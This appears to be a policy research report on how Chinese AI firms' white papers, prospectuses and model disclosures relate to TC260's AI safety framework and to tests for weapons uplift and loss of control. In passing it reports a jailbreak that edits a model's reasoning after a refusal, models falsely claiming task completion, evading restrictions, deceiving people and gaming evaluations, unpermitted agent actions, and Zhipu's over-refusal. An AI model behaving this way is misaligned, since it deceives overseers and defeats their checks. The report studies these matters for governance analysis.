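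CAICT's long 2026 guide on AI safety does not cite TC260's framework. CAICT almost certainly knew of the framework, since the guide covers the CAC's campaigns against AI abuse and the CAC's draft rules on humanlike chatbots. For standards, the guide cites a committee of CAICT's parent ministry, which had published a plan for AI safety standards in July 2025. Institutional loyalty may partly explain this, since the framework falls under the CAC. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for help with the guide, so several signatories contributed to it.

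CAICT may even have influenced the framework on loss of control. It described AI systems resisting shutdown and behaving differently under test eight months before TC260 included both in version 3.0's box of incidents. TC260 credits only "industry reports", so it may have drawn on CAICT's guide or directly on the foreign studies that CAICT cites.

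## Company white papers, annual reports and share prospectuses

In a joint white paper in July 2025, Huawei, Baidu, 360 and five other companies cited version 1.0 of the framework twice, both times as background on policy and standards. They classified AI risks differently from the framework, left out weapons, and used 失控 (loss of control) only for a malfunctioning robot. ByteDance's cloud business covered many of the same topics in its own white paper, but didn't mention the framework in the chapters on regulation and risk.

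When these companies describe how they test models, they refer to the national standard on generative AI services, which has no test for AI that escapes human control.

### Version 1.0 as policy background

China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), or "White Paper on AI Safety Governance", has twelve institutional authors. The research institute of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, led the writing. The other companies involved were Huawei, Baidu, 360, the security firms Qi An Xin and Eversec, the server maker xFusion and the research arm of the carmaker BAIC. Three universities and a research centre for educational technology also took part. The white paper is partly a guide and partly a catalogue, with one chapter presenting products from seven of the eight companies.

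The first citation is in a history of AI policy that lists nine Chinese documents from 2019 to March 2025. The history gives the framework one paragraph, much like the others. The paragraph names TC260, the date and the version, and summarises the four principles of version 1.0: a tolerant but prudent approach, agile governance based on risk, a combination of technical and managerial measures, and open cooperation. It calls the framework a technical guide (技术指南). The history doesn't mention the framework's list of 26 risks or its advice to developers, which are the parts a company could apply.

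The second citation describes TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025, compiled partly to help carry out (支撑落实) the framework. At least one author therefore knew that the framework was supposed to lead to standards. All twelve institutions hold the copyright, but readers can't tell who wrote the policy chapter. A China Unicom researcher could have written it without help from Huawei or Baidu.

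A text search would find a third apparent citation in the preface, which presents the paper's solutions "under the AI safety governance framework" (人工智能安全治理框架). The wording matches TC260's title exactly, but it almost certainly refers to the paper's own scheme, because it lacks the marks 《》 that Chinese writers put around titles and the preface goes on to list the authors' own fields of work, from infrastructure to applications.

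### Risks sorted by layer

China Unicom and its partners first distinguish risks that come from weaknesses in AI itself from external threats that an application faces while it runs. This distinction only partly resembles TC260's. TC260's application risks are mostly harms that AI can do to people and society, while the white paper's external threats seem to be harms that attackers do to AI. The white paper then groups risks into four layers: infrastructure, data, models and algorithms, and applications.

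The white paper doesn't use the terms 内生 (inherent) and 应用 (application) as a pair, so it doesn't count as shared classification. Its layers could come from version 1.0's groups of inherent risks, with applications added. But CAICT's guide of December 2024 has similar layers, and an engineer at a cloud company would probably arrive at them without reading either document.

#### One robot and a drifting agent

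The word 失控 ("loss of control") appears in a passage on robots and other embodied AI. According to the passage, people may get hurt if attackers exploit weaknesses in the platform that manages a robot, or if the robot's algorithm makes a wrong decision. Its two examples are a service robot whose operation goes out of control (服务机器人操作失控) and an accident with a self-driving car. Here the word refers to a product fault, as "loss of control" did when TC260 used it for self-driving cars in version 1.0.

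The white paper comes closest to the more alarming sense of the word in a passage on AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, though the passage doesn't use the word. It warns that an agent's decisions are hard to predict and may gradually drift from its original goal (偏离原始目标). TC260 made a similar point 14 months later, when version 3.0 added behaviour that departs from expectations. The white paper, however, attributes the drift to feedback from the environment or an attack, and doesn't consider an agent that deceives its operators or refuses to stop. Its remedies are to record each step of the agent's decisions, audit it regularly, guard against third-party agents that ask for too much data, and secure communication between agents.

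The paper also predicts that future models will have a greater capacity for "self-evolution" (自我进化能力) and presents this as technical progress, which fits poorly with the framework. TC260 had told providers in TC260-003 to be cautious about AI that can modify itself. The term may refer only to models that improve through use, but a writer who had TC260's concern in mind would probably have added a caution.

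For surgical robots, the white paper recommends an emergency brake that triggers automatically when the arm strays too far from its planned path. It made this recommendation two months before version 2.0 introduced circuit breakers. Automatic stops have long been used in engineering, so a company's reporting one is not enough on its own to show that it took up the framework.

#### Abuse without weapons

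Disinformation, deepfakes and, rather oddly, a lack of transparency towards users are listed under the heading 滥用 (abuse). There is no mention of weapons and no item on people who use AI to attack computer systems, although TC260 had covered such attacks twice in version 1.0.

The white paper discusses cyberattacks at length, but nearly always with AI as the target. Attackers steal a model's parameters, poison its training data, or write prompts that make it ignore its safety rules. In one technique, an attacker provokes a refusal, studies the model's written reasoning, and edits that reasoning so that the request seems legitimate. The section on programming covers accidental risks. AI-written code may contain common security holes, and programmers who trust the AI may not check it.

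These omissions are more informative than most, because the paper's writers had read at least some of version 1.0 and had room to cover weapons and uncontrollable AI in about 17 pages on risks. The paper is presumably meant for businesses that want to use AI without leaking data or breaking the law, and a customer such as a hospital has little reason to pay for protection against a model that copies itself.

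### ByteDance's guide for cloud customers

*生成式AI安全白皮书* ("Generative AI Security White Paper", 2025), from ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, refers to a government policy of August 2025, so it appeared at least 11 months after version 1.0 and possibly after version 2.0. Its purpose is to persuade customers that they can safely run AI on ByteDance's servers. Volcano Engine has many such customers, and cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that it had 49.2 percent of China's public-cloud market for large-model services in the first half of 2025.

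The first risk in the white paper is regulation. ByteDance lists China's cybersecurity, data and personal information laws, its rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models. It does not list the framework. ByteDance probably knew about it, because the company reports in the same document that it takes part in TC260's work and contributed to two national standards, one on AI computing platforms and one on big-data services. It probably left the framework out because a document that creates no obligation was not worth a customer's attention. The EU code is also voluntary, but ByteDance mentions it as a supporting measure for a binding law.

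ByteDance sorts the other risks into data privacy and generative AI security, and divides generative AI security by layer into infrastructure, models and agents. This scheme is closer to China Unicom's than to TC260's risk families.

#### Familiar words with other meanings

Several terms in the white paper resemble the framework's but have narrower meanings. ByteDance uses 滥用 ("abuse") for the unauthorized use of computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency, and for an agent's harmful use of tools when access controls are weak. It also describes the abuse of a model's capabilities through hostile prompts and poisoned data. None of these uses refers to weapons.

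"Red line" (红线) is also easy to misread. In the debate about extreme risks, a red line is a capability or behaviour that developers must never allow, such as deception. ByteDance uses the term for forbidden content. If a user's question crosses a red line, the model gives a stock reply. For the next category down, high-risk (高危), the model gives the authoritative official answer, and for the grey category below that, it adds guidance on values. 360 uses "red line" in the same way as ByteDance in the joint white paper.

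In the July 2025 revision of the joint industry commitments, companies promised to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景), which Zhang and colleagues thought might refer to catastrophic misuse. But in the white paper of Volcano Engine, one of the original signatories, 高危 is a grade of sensitive content. A signatory could therefore have read the promise as one about content moderation, though this doesn't settle what CAICT meant by the phrase.

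#### Agent controls before version 3.0

ByteDance's section on agents most resembles the framework, but it resembles version 3.0, which did not yet exist. Each agent has its own identity instead of using its user's. When an agent requests access to something, the system checks whether both the agent and the user are allowed to have it. Credentials expire quickly and grant as few permissions as possible. ByteDance also turns off high-risk operations by default in the tools that customers can try on its platform.

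Another product, AgentArmor, records an agent's actions as it runs, compares them with the user's request and a security policy, and then allows, blocks or corrects them. ByteDance says this is needed because agents trust input from unsafe sources, have too much access to their users' resources, work in ambiguous natural language, and send out information with too little control. An outsider can exploit these weaknesses to hijack the agent's goal.

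ByteDance presents the monitor as protection against hijacking, though it might also catch an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. The chapters on risk do not contain the word 失控 ("loss of control").

ByteDance described agent identities and minimal permissions at least eight months before TC260 recommended them in version 3.0's appendix, so it cannot have taken them from there. Both may have drawn on common security practice, or TC260 may have written down what companies were already doing. If ByteDance now announces that its agent platform follows version 3.0, that will count as a citation, but these features will not be evidence that the framework changed the platform.

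### Tests based on the national standard

Both white papers are more specific about testing than about policy, and both name the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. China Unicom reports that it strictly follows the standard and has built around a million test items in 5 categories and 31 types. The standard's appendix has the same number of types. China Unicom uses another model as a judge, then retrains the tested model on the weaknesses found. ByteDance has written several question banks based on the standard, and an in-house team of attackers looks for further failures. It follows a companion standard, GB/T 45652, for training data.

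Under the four grades, the companies' tests would count as practice if they were tied to the framework, but the companies tied them to the standard. The companies do give evidence that TC260's work reaches their engineers, but it reaches them as a list of risks with pass marks.

The companies may run other tests that they don't describe, and regulators certainly have tests of their own. In the joint white paper, Zhejiang University reports that its evaluation platform tested 16 large models, including language and vision models, for the CAC against six categories of safety measures. It doesn't name the models or give results. The developers of these models may know much more about what the CAC considers dangerous than their publications suggest.

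The discussion of alignment also focuses on content. China Unicom and its partners describe alignment as making the values in a model's output match human values. They propose to filter the training data, train the model with human feedback and correct harmful answers before the user sees them. These measures are useful for a chatbot, but they would not necessarily reveal a model that gives acceptable answers in tests and behaves differently elsewhere.

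### Security vendors and model developers

In the joint white paper, the security vendors 360 and Qi An Xin wrote about hostile prompts, leaked data and illegal content, much as the developer Baidu did. They did not write more about frightening scenarios than developers did, even though they earn money from the risks they describe.

Their customers are a likely reason. The Chinese consultancy 数世咨询 surveyed vendors that sell protection for large models and found that demand had begun to surge in 2025, driven mainly by compliance. It expects business needs to become a second driver later. Customers who buy security to satisfy a regulator want protection against whatever the regulator checks, so vendors can't sell much protection against loss of control until regulators test for it.

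The products match this account. 360's content guardrail checks every question before it reaches the customer's model. It refuses forbidden questions, sends sensitive ones to a separate model that gives safe answers, and lets harmless ones through. It also checks the reply. A second 360 product scans AI systems for known flaws, using a database that covers more than 1,000 types of software component and 500 vulnerabilities. Qi An Xin sells an isolated zone for models and data, controls that strictly limit what privileged staff may do, and simulated attacks that look for weaknesses.

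Huawei and Baidu concentrated on protecting their assets. Huawei's method scrambles a model's parameters and the user's data inside a secure part of its Ascend chips, so that even an intruder with high-level access to the server can't read them. Baidu encrypts models as they move between departments or to a customer's own computers, to prevent theft of the models or their training methods. Both companies present this as a matter of privacy and intellectual property, but stolen parameters can also be a safety problem, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards.

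Some companies, however, are both vendors and developers. ByteDance sells a firewall for language models, Baidu offers moderation, and 360 develops models as well as security software. All three describe risks for which they have a product. The joint white paper largely follows this pattern. Its chapter on solutions uses the same four layers as its chapter on risks, although some risks, such as those of AI in news and finance, have no section of their own among the solutions.

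Four months later, 360 went further in its own *Large Model Security White Paper* (大模型安全白皮书). The company released it on 8 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, less than eight weeks after version 2.0 of the framework, according to Huanqiu's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025). 360 argued that security firms know too little about AI and AI firms too little about attacks, so the industry needs a company with experience in both. It grouped the problems into traditional, content, application and future security.

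Huanqiu reports that 360 also used the launch to warn that state cyber units and criminal groups use AI to mass-produce "attack weapons" (攻击武器), meaning cyber tools, not nuclear or biological arms. A security company could have known this without the framework. Of the misuse risks, this one also best suits a security vendor's commercial interests, because customers can buy a defence against it. The category "future security" might include AI that escapes human control, but the name is too vague to tell.

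### What a share prospectus can show

Zhipu and MiniMax both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong around the turn of 2026, so their listing documents appeared more than three months after version 2.0. Zhipu priced its 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Trading was to start on 8 January 2026. MiniMax filed its prospectus on 31 December 2025 and hoped to raise up to HK$4.2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). Its shares were due to start trading on 9 January.

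A company publishes a white paper to win customers or goodwill and can leave out whatever is awkward, but in a prospectus it has to tell investors about matters that could affect the value of their shares. Under Hong Kong law, investors can claim compensation from the company's directors for losses caused by an untrue statement in a prospectus, and making such a statement can also be a crime.

MiniMax's listing documents contain two disclosures that would be unlikely to appear in a company's white paper on responsible AI. MiniMax told investors that it had made operating losses since it was founded and might continue to. In a document filed in December 2025, it also denied allegations by major US film studios that its video platform Hailuo AI infringes their copyright, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

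#### Warnings and factual claims

A warning in a prospectus helps protect the company against legal liability. If something goes wrong, the directors can point out that they told investors it might, so lawyers have reason to include even remote dangers. A sentence such as "our models may act outside human control" would therefore show only that someone thought of the risk or copied the sentence from another company's prospectus.

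A claim about the company's own conduct is riskier to make. If Zhipu or MiniMax wrote in a prospectus that it had tested its models as TC260's framework recommends, and it had not, the directors might be held responsible. Such a statement in a prospectus would be the best evidence of practice that any corporate publication could offer, much better than the same statement in a white paper.

Chinese AI companies that list in Hong Kong already use standard language to warn investors that flaws in AI or its improper use, by them or by others, could damage their reputation and make the public less willing to accept AI. The Chinese wording can be 不當使用 (improper use), which is not one of TC260's three terms for misuse. Such a warning concerns the company's income, and a lawyer could write it without having seen the framework.

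Little can also be inferred from a prospectus that doesn't mention the risk of runaway AI. Directors disclose what could matter to shareholders, and they may regard this risk as too unlikely or too distant to matter. But MiniMax told investors that it aims to build AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, so it can't easily argue that human control over such systems is irrelevant to its future.

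Zhipu's registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, so a search for "Zhipu" on the Hong Kong exchange's website may miss its filings. Many filings on the site are not prospectuses. An announcement about Knowledge Atlas Technology, for example, is marked as being for information only and not a prospectus, and it carries a disclaimer of liability for its contents. The exchange also publishes drafts in which applicants have blacked out details of the offer. A quotation has the legal weight described here only if it comes from the final prospectus.

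#### MiniMax's first annual report

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) appeared in April 2026, seven months after version 2.0. It includes a 31-page sustainability report, where a statement on AI safety would naturally appear. We have not yet checked whether that report or the risk chapters of both companies' prospectuses name the framework or use its categories.

The Hong Kong exchange requires listed companies to cover matters such as product responsibility and data privacy in their sustainability reports, so MiniMax's report would include a passage on privacy even without any influence from TC260. The exchange has no equivalent requirement for loss of control or weapons knowledge, so any passage MiniMax wrote on either would be voluntary and therefore more interesting.

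### Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent, SenseTime and iFlytek

The later white papers and sustainability reports of these five companies have not been checked either. The Indian newspaper Mint gives a brief second-hand account of Alibaba and Tencent in a comparison of safety measures at large Chinese and American developers, but it doesn't name the documents it used. It reports that the principles for Alibaba's Qwen models include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight, and that Tencent has an AI safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, which sounds like another scheme based on layers. This vocabulary is too general to suggest that the companies took it from TC260, and Alibaba had already written about human control in 2024.

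Staff from several of these companies worked on a report that is far more explicit about loss of control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, dated November 2026, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, 360, Qi An Xin and MiniMax. It defines catastrophic and existential risks mainly as highly autonomous systems escaping control, AI deceiving people or copying itself, and dangerous capabilities spreading. It also recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and providing ways for people to take over a system or shut it down.

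Attributing these views to the companies would be a mistake. The writing group came from Renmin University, a Beijing institute for AI safety, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference. The companies' staff appear in a much longer list of people who belong to the conference's programme or supplied material or comments. A contributor from Tencent, for example, might have commented only on a single paragraph about fraud. The conference also states that the report does not represent the position of any individual or institution.

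The definition also doesn't look like TC260's. It includes deception, which version 1.0 lacked, and omits self-awareness, the most distinctive element of version 1.0's sequence. The report's five groups of risk, from misuse and crime to catastrophic risks, don't match the framework's three families either. The co-leader from outside China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge, so the wording may well come from the international literature. The list of contributors does show that employees of eight large Chinese companies were willing to put their names to a report that takes loss of control seriously.

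In the table below, "not checked" means that the publication's wording has not yet been compared with TC260's. It does not imply that the company ignored the framework.

| Company | Publication after 9 September 2024 | Names the framework? | How it sorts risks | 失控 (loss of control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Baidu | Joint white paper, July 2025 | Version 1.0, twice | Infrastructure, data, models, applications | Robot fault |
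| 360 | Same joint white paper | Version 1.0, twice | As above | Robot fault |
| 360 | Own white paper, November 2025 | Not checked | Traditional, content, application, future | Not checked |
| ByteDance | Volcano Engine white paper, 2025 | Not in its chapters on regulation and risk | Compliance, data privacy, generative AI by layer | Not in those chapters |
| Zhipu | Prospectus, December 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
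| MiniMax | Prospectus, December 2025; annual report, April 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent, SenseTime, iFlytek | White papers and sustainability reports | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The schemes in the fourth column have little in common except that they cover data and models. In January 2026, 16 months after version 1.0, CAICT still wrote that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action. CAICT was introducing its own framework at the time, so it had reason to stress the need. But the white papers support its point, because the companies that write about AI risk hadn't settled on TC260's categories or anyone else's.

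### Before-and-after comparisons

Comparing similar texts that a company published before and after a version of the framework gives a rough test of that version's influence. The July 2025 white paper allows such a comparison because China Unicom presents it as an upgrade of its *人工智能内生安全白皮书（2024）*. The older title contains 内生, the word for TC260's first family of risks. The new edition uses that word only when naming the old one, and its title instead has 安全治理 (safety governance), as the framework's title does.

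This change is hard to interpret as uptake, because China Unicom's new wording is closer to the framework's title but further from its categories. The earlier word might not have come from TC260. Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin have long used 内生安全 to mean protection built into a system from the start, while TC260 used 内生 for risks that come with the technology. The older title gives only a year, so it is unclear whether that edition appeared before or after 9 September 2024.

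360's two white papers came out in July and November 2025, before and after version 2.0. The risk categories changed between them, but the new ones don't include derivative risks (衍生风险), the category TC260 had just added. The comparison is weak because China Unicom led the first paper and the second was 360's own, so 360 may have preferred the new categories all along.

Alibaba's 2024 paper with Tsinghua is the best baseline available from any company. It doesn't use the three families together or the phrase about losing control over weapons knowledge, so either one in a later Alibaba white paper would be a sign of the framework's influence.

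Annual publications are easier to compare than occasional white papers because a company tends to keep the same headings from year to year, which makes new passages easy to find. Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime report to investors every year. Their reports for 2023 came out before version 1.0, those for 2024 between versions 1.0 and 2.0, and those for 2025 after version 2.0. MiniMax's only annual report so far came out between versions 2.0 and 3.0, so its report for 2026 will be its first that could show an effect of version 3.0.

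## Model reports and company safety frameworks

By June 2026, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had published no results on whether their flagship models could help someone build a weapon, or might deceive or evade the people in charge of them. This finding is from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine AI companies. The three companies also had not published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies in which a developer says in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it would do about them.

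A model report, also called a technical report, model card or system card, describes how a company built and tested one model. It is the most natural place for a company to show uptake at the "practice" grade, which means tying a measure it has taken to TC260's framework.

### Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and sorted the companies' reported tests by type of risk. The table gives their entries for three Chinese models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as an example of detailed disclosure. Zhipu appears in the index as Z.ai, its current English name. "Scheming" means that a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

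| Risk | DeepSeek V4 | Zhipu GLM-5 | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | None reported | Safety evaluation mentioned, no details | None reported | Attempts by 11 experts to get dangerous help; virology tasks |
| Cyberattack | None reported | A capability score only | None reported | Three sets of hacking tasks; tests by the UK government |
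| AI that speeds up AI research | None reported | None reported | None reported | Tracking of capability over time; staff surveys |
| Scheming and misalignment | None reported | None reported | None reported | Audits of behaviour; tests of covert abilities |
| Manipulation | None reported | None reported | None reported | Scenarios on voter suppression and polarisation |

Zhipu's capability score comes from CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge the cyber risk of Opus 4.7, but Zhipu did not present its score as part of a risk assessment, so the institute didn't count it as a risk assessment. The score is still useful to anyone worried about misuse, but Zhipu didn't say how it would act on such results, for example at what score it would restrict access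 to a model.

Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, according to the index. Zhipu published no details that would show whether those evaluations covered weapons.

TC260 had asked for more than this. According to the institute's summary of version 2.0, TC260 recommends that developers run regular safety evaluations with a defined purpose and scope, and regularly test whether their models pose technical risks of loss of control. V4 and GLM-5 came out in 2026, after that version. If DeepSeek or Zhipu had reported such a test and named the framework as the reason, it would have been a clear case of a company putting the framework into practice. But the institute looked for tests, not TC260's vocabulary, so a model report could mention "derivative risks" or cite the framework without the index recording it.

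For the model under review, none of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without AI. None had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported some testing by outsiders before release. Zhipu said in the institute's survey that it had commissioned no such testing for GLM-5, and the institute found no public mention of any for V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max.

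#### Alibaba's agents and DeepSeek's training

Alibaba's record is less clear than the table suggests. The index credits it with being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, but the entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is blank, perhaps because the disclosures were about another system. The reviewers also mention an Alibaba incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission", which one of them thought the company had handled properly.

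This is the closest any of the three comes to a public account of loss of control. TC260 listed similar behaviour in version 3.0 but named no developers, so it is unclear whether it had Alibaba's case in mind. If Alibaba now describes the incident in version 3.0's terms, it will have adopted TC260's vocabulary for a problem it already knew about.

DeepSeek has described its safety methods but not their results. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it assesses safety and runs red-team tests throughout development, and adds safety data during training to make the model itself safer. For agents, it recommends limiting permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations. ByteDance was already selling similar controls in 2025, so this advice is not evidence that version 3.0 influenced DeepSeek.

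DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature* is about R1, a model older than V4, so the blank entries for V4 don't show what DeepSeek had tested by then. The paper was almost certainly finished before TC260 released version 2.0 on the 15th of that month, which means DeepSeek could have used only version 1.0 in writing it. Whether it did is still an open question, because the paper's safety passages have yet to be compared with TC260's wording. The model reports from Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, which the index does not cover, also need this comparison before their use of the framework can be judged.

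According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. If Moonshot publishes an account of the review, it would show whether the company treats the problem as a failure of content moderation or as the spread of weapons knowledge that TC260 described in version 2.0.

### How Chinese models do in outside tests

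Chinese models are not generally worse at refusing harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute included results from two Stanford benchmarks, both scored from 0 to 1. HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government rules and company policies.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
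|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-max-preview | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Zhipu GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Alibaba had the best result of the eight models on the first benchmark, and Zhipu had the best on the second, AIR-Bench. China's filing rules may have helped, since they require models to refuse forbidden questions. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 may also do well on AIR-Bench partly because it refuses too much. It scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks the balance between being helpful and being harmless, far below every other Chinese or American model with a result.

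High refusal scores cannot replace the missing tests for weapons and hacking. A refusal test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while a test for dangerous capabilities measures what it could do if someone got past its refusals. To measure this, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also tested versions of their models with some or all of the refusal training removed. The difference matters more for open models, because their users can remove the refusals.

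Foreign governments have started to assess Chinese models themselves. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Zhipu's later model GLM-5.2, using its own tests and Zhipu's published results. Mint reported that, in controlled experiments, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek made false claims about finishing tasks, tried to get round restrictions and deceived people.

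### No frontier safety framework from a mainland company

*Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the standard list of frontier safety frameworks. It is published by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI and proposed such policies in 2023. The list names twelve companies that have published a framework. None is from mainland China, though the list includes other non-American companies, such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

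MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments after Zhipu, and so also promised to publish a safety framework. METR lists all three among the signatories that have not published one, along with Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) still lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute again found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The Seoul deadline was early 2025, so Zhipu was by then more than a year late. MiniMax and 01.AI could have published a framework since December without either organisation recording it.

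METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds and that nine state conditions for halting a model's release. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. TC260's grading method instead starts from how people use a system.

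These documents also show which words would be poor evidence of TC260's influence. xAI sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control, and Naver into loss of control and misuse, so a MiniMax framework with those two headings would simply be following the usual pattern. A framework with inherent, application and derivative risks, or with missiles in its list of weapons, would be much stronger evidence.

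#### Why Chinese developers have not published one

One possible reason is that Chinese companies release so many open models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures against theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). A company that releases its weights openly doesn't need to protect them from theft, and it can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But Meta published a framework in which it said it remained committed to open release, so a company that releases open models can still have a framework.

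The law is a better explanation. California requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to writing one, but no Chinese rule requires one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. They argue that the safety policies would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing system for emergencies.

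Zhipu may have parts of a framework that it hasn't published. In the index's winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams and a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The policy suggests that someone at Zhipu had thought about where such a threshold would lie. The quoted phrase isn't evidence of Zhipu's own wording, because the institute also used it in its entry on OpenAI.

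Zhipu had also indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In summer 2026, the reviewers still found little evidence that the company was engaging with such risks.

Publishing a framework does not prove careful practice, either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Measures against loss of control were among the weakest parts, since most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Stelling and colleagues could still score these companies and identify missing commitments because they had texts to examine,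 whereas DeepSeek has published no framework that could be assessed this way.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which limits what test results can show. A Chinese developer that began publishing results would face the same difficulty as its American competitors.

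### The thresholds proposed in Shanghai

Chinese developers have a domestic template for safety frameworks. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt, and they have since revised it. It covers thresholds in much more detail than any version of TC260's framework.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the Shanghai text uses two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches one, the developer should add protective measures and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The thresholds cover dangers including offensive hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

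For biology, one red line is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers are supposed to measure how close a model is to this line with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which test knowledge and skills relevant to biological research. The assessment begins before training, with a forecast of the model's capabilities, and continues after release.

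The recommended tests are publicly available, and other developers already use them. Google DeepMind used LAB-Bench for its Gemini models, and xAI used questions from WMDP for Grok 4.1. Zhipu or Alibaba could run both and publish the scores alongside their coding results. The blank entries in the index are therefore probably not because companies don't know of suitable tests, though a company might reasonably hesitate to publish scores showing that its model knows a lot about pathogens.

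There is no public sign that any company has adopted the Shanghai thresholds. In June 2026, 11 months after the Shanghai text appeared, the institute searched and found no safety framework of any kind from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Company staff may consult the text internally. DeepSeek's reported but unpublished tests for self-replication and hacking covered similar risks, but nothing connects them to the text or to TC260.

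The term "red line" alone would not be evidence that a company drew on the Shanghai text, because the term is also used for forbidden content. The text's title is also easily confused with xAI's Risk Management Framework or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If a Chinese company does set yellow and red lines for loss of control, it probably took them from the Shanghai text rather than TC260's framework, even if it cites both.

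### The grades and how reviewers reached them

The summer 2026 index rates companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts received the evidence and graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice. They could choose how to weight the indicators within each area. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

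| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

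Zhipu and Alibaba avoided an F for safety frameworks because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams and for signing voluntary commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. The institute had added two indicators and one reviewer since the previous edition, so the drop in DeepSeek's overall grade is not good evidence that the company became more careless.

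Some indicators put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Under information sharing, reviewers consider whether a company reports to the G7 (of which China is not a member), signed the EU's code of practice, and answered the institute's own survey. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company could manage its risks well and still lose marks on all three counts.

These indicators don't explain the worst results, which are in risk assessment and existential safety. The institute also tried to be fair by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Some companies outside China also got low grades. xAI failed, and Mistral, a French company, came last.

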